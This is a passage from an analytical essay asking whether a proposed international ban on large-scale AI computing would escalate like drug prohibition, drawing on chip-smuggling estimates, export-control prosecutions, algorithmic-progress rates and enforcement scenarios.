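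Epoch AI made its estimate of chip smuggling in two ways. The first took known allegations, totalling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted them for false reports and undetected cases, which gave a central figure of 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, and gave 700,000. The agreement between the two gives the estimate some support but doesn't confirm it, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

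Epoch AI based that share on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it considered closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. Chips come from a known manufacturer and leave invoices and shipping records, so investigators who catch one smuggler can often reconstruct earlier deals. But they may do so too late to stop the chips.

Demand for smuggled chips responded quickly to the rules. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips in China between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. Lifting the ban seemed to reduce illegal demand at first, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, so the later effect is unclear. Smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In the 2009 cocaine figures, the wholesale price of a kilogram in Los Angeles was about eight times the price on leaving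 Colombia. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that smuggling chips has not yet been very risky or expensive.

Selling these chips is legal inside China, which makes enforcement much harder for the US. In 2024, reporters found dozens of dealers advertising openly. A treaty that included China would oblige its police to act against them, so the current record probably understates what joint enforcement could achieve. The record is still a warning for Plan A, which expects governments to miss 1.5 per cent of computing power, because smugglers appear to have moved about twice that share. The treaty would also rely on China's government to close this market, even though it would have the strongest reason to keep some of the chips.

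The controls have still had some effect. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, which was less than a tenth of the world total. China would almost certainly have bought more without the controls, but how much more is uncertain because its government has also discouraged some purchases to help domestic chipmakers.

### Prosecutions, remote access and new bills

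The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors charged several employees and arrested an executive for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that most of the servers did. A much smaller case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal involving 1,776 H100 chips.

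The other very large allegation involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may never have gone to China, and Epoch AI allows for this in its model. The smallest case on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions involves a college student with six chips, while the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together make up almost nine-tenths of the list's computing power.

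Until recently, Chinese companies could also use restricted chips legally by renting them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Officials widened the controls to close a gap that buyers had found, much as governments extended drug bans to precursors. But renting had been legal and visible, so officials did not need to uncover a smuggling network first.

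Congress may go further. The Washington Sun reported in December 2026 that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals, none of which has become law. Two of them are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The power to limit capabilities comes closest to a computing ban, but the draft has only one Republican backer.

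### Who has borne the burden

Companies have borne most of the burden of American chip controls so far. Nvidia has lost sales, exporters have had to investigate their customers, and foreign data centres have had to disclose more about their business. The people facing prison are mainly executives, employees and brokers accused of moving chips for money. Owners of ordinary laptops and phones have had no new duties, because a single H100 costs up to $40,000 and normally only businesses and institutions buy them.

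Plan A would place most of the burden on companies, unless growth in consumer hardware led governments to restrict that hardware. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, even a researcher who had never bought or sold a chip could face interviews with foreign officials, monitoring of later jobs and punishment for publishing a better way to train AI.

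## Whether a computing ban would escalate in the same way

The fourth step of the argument is that a computing ban would share the causes that made drug enforcement grow. Today it would share few of them, because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and hide. But the computing needed for a given AI ability falls every year, and several of the missing causes would appear as this requirement fell. Another cause, the pressure to stop nearly every violation, would be stronger from the start than it is in drug policy.

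### Factories, buildings and small violations

Drug production kept moving to escape enforcement, which chip production could not easily do. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and helped write its draft treaty, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on new chips to keep working even if a dangerous system came to need far fewer of them, because officials would track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. A secret chip factory would also be larger than the secret data centre it supplied, and so easier to find.

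The smallest drug offence involves a gram or less, so police search pockets and homes. A dangerous training run needs far more equipment. According to Alexander, the largest successful run spread across separate sites was about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips. The draft treaty sets its limits low to leave a margin for error, so somebody with 20 unregistered H100s would break the rules but could not build anything close to superintelligence. How harshly to treat such people would be a political choice, as it is with drug users.

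The size of a violation also determines what a search involves. A site with 10,000 H100s needs tall cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Meanwhile, the number of places to check grows as the data centres get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, by an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need. Millions of other businesses use a similar amount of electricity. If a detection method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites, inspectors would needlessly visit 3 to 13 data centres at the 10-megawatt threshold and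 100 to 300 at the 0.1-megawatt threshold. If they also had to screen the other businesses, there would be tens of thousands of false alarms. Justice Souter's objection to drug dogs, that they raise false alarms, would also apply to using electricity bills to find data centres.

### Who would report a violation

Police turned to informants and wiretaps because neither party to a drug sale complains. A secret training run also has no immediate victim to report it. But a run on 10,000 chips involves engineers, builders, chip dealers and a power company, any of whom could report it. Companies that obeyed the limit would also have a commercial reason to report a rival that did not. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, and a few friends with 16 chips would be about as unlikely to report themselves as a drug dealer and a customer are.

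Banned research would be the activity most like a drug sale, however many chips a dangerous system needed. If one researcher tells another about a better way to train AI, neither has a reason to complain and nobody else knows. Research is easier to police than drug use because there are few experts, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state might keep inspectors out of its classified laboratories. Officials could well ask for access to researchers' private messages years before they needed to look for small clusters.

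### The comparison with Xanax

Alexander accepts much of what critics say about drug prohibition, including that cocaine bans led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports, and to cartels and paramilitaries abroad. But he thinks the chip rules in Plan A are more like American rules for Xanax, a prescription drug for anxiety. Its makers and pharmacies register, accept inspection and guard their stock, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can check. A month's supply still costs about $14. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but most other people never notice the system.

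Alexander guesses that chip rules would raise prices by perhaps a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for burdensome regulation. His first figure was the 75th percentile, but a chip expert he consulted suggested the 95th.

The comparison fits most chip buyers. A hospital or a bank could still get AI chips legally under Plan A, so it would have little reason to deal with a smuggler. The comparison fits badly for anyone who wants to train a system above the permitted ceiling, because no licence would allow that. Like a cocaine user, such a buyer would have money to spend and no legal source. These buyers would be far fewer than cocaine users, but they could be very rich, and some would be governments with their own police forces.

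*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that strict control of AI chips would be more intrusive than control of uranium, which advocates sometimes cite as a precedent. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can supervise power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The essay's writer, thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to pick out only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that no known technique can do it. Strict control would therefore, the essay argues, intrude on people and industries of every kind and give great power to whoever ran it, at a time when democracies are weakening.

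How widely this objection applies depends on what inspectors need to know. Barnett hopes that monitors can distinguish training from the running of finished models without being too invasive. If they can, a law firm that uses a chatbot in a monitored data centre would not have to show anyone its documents. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they might demand to see every job the chips performed, or switch the chips off. If somebody had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to check what people were running, which is the situation feared in the essay.

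The two writers disagree less about licensing than their titles suggest. thedavidsj considers some export controls and identity checks on chip buyers justified, and Alexander's case relies mainly on such rules. They disagree mainly about whether control could stop there. Alexander responds to fears that it would expand partly by pointing to surveillance that already exists. For example, OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the authorities about a user's violent posts months before that user killed eight people in Canada. But a company reviewing its own service has less power over its users than government inspectors would, particularly if some of the inspectors worked for a rival state.

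Scher and colleagues concede more than Alexander does, because their treaty would require more. They accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. But they argue that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might then control the world's most powerful technology. To limit abuse, they suggest joint control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

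That answer compares two dangers but does not show that enforcement would stay mild. The drug record gives some reason to doubt the safeguards, since the DEA never audited its telephone records and the CIA hid violations in Peru from Congress. American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other more closely than the DEA watched itself. But they would be looking for hidden chips, and neither government would have much reason to protect the other's citizens from their own police.

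### How fast the requirement falls

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. In general, if it falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall by a total factor F is

t = ln F / ln r

What takes 10²⁴ FLOP now, the treaty's ceiling, would therefore take 10²² after ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years, and a run of that size needs no report or approval. A task that occupies 10,000 chips would fit on 16, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, after ln 625 / ln 3 = 5.9 years. This assumes that the smaller cluster runs for as long as the larger one did. Other rates give very different dates:

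| Yearly fall in computing needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10,000 chips to 16 | From 10,000 chips to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 13.7 years | 19.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

Chips also become cheaper, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the cost of the same training by a factor of 3.9 each year. A training run that needed about $300 million worth of H100s in 2025 would need $500,000 worth of hardware after 4.7 years. The treaty would slow this decline by restricting work on better chips.

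Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP already exist and the treaty lets people use them, so the dates in the table are not the dates on which a ban would fail. Nobody knows how much computing a catastrophic system would take. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP today, the limit in two other proposals, and that requirement fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach the treaty's ceiling in 6.3 years and drop below the reporting threshold in 10.5.

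### Whether threefold is the right rate

Recent estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The direct estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also have a median of about 10-fold, but they range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60-fold estimate by averaging across ability levels with subjective weights. One reader thought that 60-fold was too high and 3-fold too low.

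At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of about 1.6-fold when training data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the gains, so this figure may leave out much of what a secret developer could use. One way to exploit better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing. Distillation mainly spreads abilities that some model already has, so it would help people copy a dangerous system more than build the first one.

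The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) in November 2026. It reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these results. The loss, in logarithmic units, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

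The computing requirement is not necessarily falling seven times as fast now, because OpenAI can lower the loss by using more computing as well as by finding better methods, and the loss figures alone cannot separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which fits that explanation. The decline in loss from late 2022 to November 2026 averages roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. But even if gw is right, a regulator who had planned for steady progress would have seen very little for years and then a great deal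 in a few months.

A ban might itself slow the fall, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and past estimates come from years when the largest runs were growing quickly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole period.

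Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is usually smaller. The paper is about AI that automates its own research while the supply of chips stays fixed, but a ban would fix the size of training runs in a similar way. In a hypothetical example, a company's new methods appear to make training about 3 times as efficient over a year in which its runs also grew. Tested at the old size, they make training 2.5 times as efficient. Threefold is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a world with a ban. It could easily be wrong in either direction, and a government could not safely assume the slow end of the range.

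### Whether a ban would breed stronger methods

Drug enforcement favoured stronger drugs because they were easier to hide. Some opponents of a computing ban expect it to have a similar effect on software. Developers who could no longer buy huge clusters would look for ways to get more from a few chips, much as growers under prohibition bred stronger cannabis. AI companies may have neglected some of these efficiency improvements because adding chips was easier.

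A limit on a single measure would probably have some effect of this kind. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), notes that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic worries that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning and use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

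The treaty would close part of this gap by also counting computation used in later stages of training. It would not cover better methods, better data, or running a finished model for longer so that it can work through harder problems.

The cannabis comparison also overstates how much a ban would add to the pressure to use computing efficiently. Shipping legal drugs across a border costs so little that hardly anyone would make them stronger just to save weight, so most of the pressure to save weight comes from enforcement. AI companies already pay for every hour of computing and gain from any method that uses less. The comparison works best for a ban that limited chips but left research alone, because skilled people would have only efficiency left to improve. A ban that also stopped the leading companies' experiments would remove much of the work that now makes training cheaper.

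### Restricting research or watching ordinary machines

If the requirement keeps falling, governments must either keep lowering their limits or restrict the research that makes it fall. Otherwise the ban will gradually stop working.

Lowering the limits on computing brings officials closer to having to monitor ordinary computers. If the limits fall threefold each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that officials need to monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". Barnett similarly concludes that controlling computing power would probably no longer be feasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophic system.

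Before that point, developers might link many small clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Monitoring data transfers would resemble the DEA's collection of telephone records, since providers would have to examine the traffic of many customers to find a few.

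Restricting research avoids this but limits what people may study and publish. Barnett thinks a ban could not last more than a few months without some such restrictions. Progress can also jump suddenly, which average rates don't show. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A comparable discovery could leave officials with very little time to lower their limits on computing.

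Restrictions on researchers also assume that people do the research. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of better training methods, found with AI's help, could come as early as 2027. If models already in use could do such work, governments would have to check what people asked them to do. Monitoring would then extend from chips to ordinary users' conversations, which the treaty is meant to avoid by stopping development early.

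Plan A would instead have companies publish their methods, which would help anyone planning a violation as well as honest companies. A threefold yearly fall would compound to about 59,000-fold over the plan's ten years. The plan therefore depends on its rising ceiling and on its fallback limits for consumer chips.

A chip that handles games well but cannot train AI would be difficult to design, because both tasks consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Regulators could instead limit how efficiently consumer chips perform AI work. Manufacturers would then have a strong incentive to build chips just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 for China, and officials would have to revise the rule. Governments widened drug bans in the same way when chemists altered molecules to get around them. Of the five kinds of escalation, a computing ban would be most likely to repeat the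 expanding list of restricted goods.

### How much leakage a ban could tolerate

A drug ban that halves drug use prevents a great deal of harm, even if millions of people still break it. If customs officers miss a kilogram of cocaine, the harm is roughly that of one more kilogram. But a computing ban meant to prevent extinction might fail completely if one group succeeded in breaking it once.

Percentages can therefore be misleading. Stopping 98.5 per cent of drug shipments would nearly end the trade, but if governments found 98.5 per cent of the existing 20 million AI chips, as Plan A predicts, about 300,000 would still be missing. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

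The number of possible violators matters just as much. Suppose that five secret projects could each build a catastrophic system, and that officials have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If officials have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each project, it falls to 5 per cent. But if cheaper training allows 200 groups to try, it rises to 87 per cent even at the 99 per cent rate. Officials who believed these numbers would have a strong argument for new powers after every near miss. They might have one even without a near miss, because finding no violations might only mean that the violators had hidden them well.

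Once one violator had trained a banned model, later violations could be much smaller. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run it. Each of the largest openly available models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The ban on building data centres would then become a ban on possessing a file, which is easier to hide than heroin and costs almost nothing to copy.

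There are also good arguments that a computing ban would not escalate in the same way. To run a dangerous project, somebody would have to gather thousands of unmonitored chips, power them and find people who know how to use them, which gives officials several chances to notice. The treaty's limits are low enough that a group could break them and still be far from superintelligence. And if dangerous projects must be large, governments can check that there are none. Officials might then have little reason to expand a chip ban that visibly worked, as with methaqualone.

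Advocates may also value delay. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but they say even five years might reduce the risk substantially. Someone who agrees can accept a ban that people will eventually evade, much as a drug official can accept shrinking the drug market without eliminating it.

If a computing ban were failing, governments might abandon it rather than enforce it more strictly. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government that suspected another was close to succeeding might well choose to race. The ban would then collapse, as alcohol prohibition did, but because governments feared that a rival would build superintelligence first.

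Low tolerance for leakage therefore gives officials a motive to escalate, but how they escalate depends on the size of a violation. As long as dangerous projects are large, officials can gain more certainty by watching factories and big data centres more closely. If small projects became dangerous, officials could gain more certainty only by searching more places and watching more people.

### Enforcement under three conditions

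The table sets out what a ban would need as the smallest dangerous cluster shrinks.

| Smallest dangerous cluster | Main enforcement | Who comes under it | Nearest drug precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Chip tracking, licences, inspectors on site, satellite images | Chip makers and the owners of perhaps 1,300 large data centres | Methaqualone powder and licensed medicines |
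| Below 10,000, down to about 16 | Sales records, informants, searches of ordinary buildings, checks on researchers and internet traffic | Tens of thousands of businesses, universities and researchers | Precursor chemicals and bank reports |
| Consumer hardware | Altered chips, monitoring software, searches of homes | Anyone with a computer | Drug possession |

If only large clusters are dangerous, Alexander's comparison with licensed medicines roughly holds for most people. Police would have little reason to raid homes or search people on the street. Governments would still need to find the large clusters that already exist, and the owners of lawful data centres would have to accept inspectors. The most serious risk of force would be between countries, because a state outside the treaty could openly build a huge data centre and refuse to stop. Whether other countries then attacked it would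 depend on their leaders, as the boat strikes did.

If small clusters were enough for banned work, several causes of escalation would return. Violations would look like ordinary business, few people would know about them, and many more groups could afford to try. Seizures could also become profitable. One H100 costs up to $40,000, almost three times the median federal cash forfeiture, so a law that let police keep the chips they seized would give them a reason to look for chips. Legislators could remove that incentive by sending the proceeds elsewhere, but they would find it harder to prevent searches based on weak evidence, because a cluster of 100 chips gives off so few signs. Research restrictions might keep small clusters from being enough for some years, but they would require monitoring researchers from the beginning.

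If dangerous training could be done on consumer hardware, there would be many times more possible violators than drug users. Nearly all of them would own their computers for innocent reasons, and searches could not rely on finding a banned object, because the computers would be legal and only using them for such training would be a crime. A government could try to control that use by coercing its whole population, as the Taliban did with poppy farmers, but every other government would have to do the same. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring on this scale, so their treaty can last only as long as its limits on research prevent dangerous training from becoming possible on a home computer.
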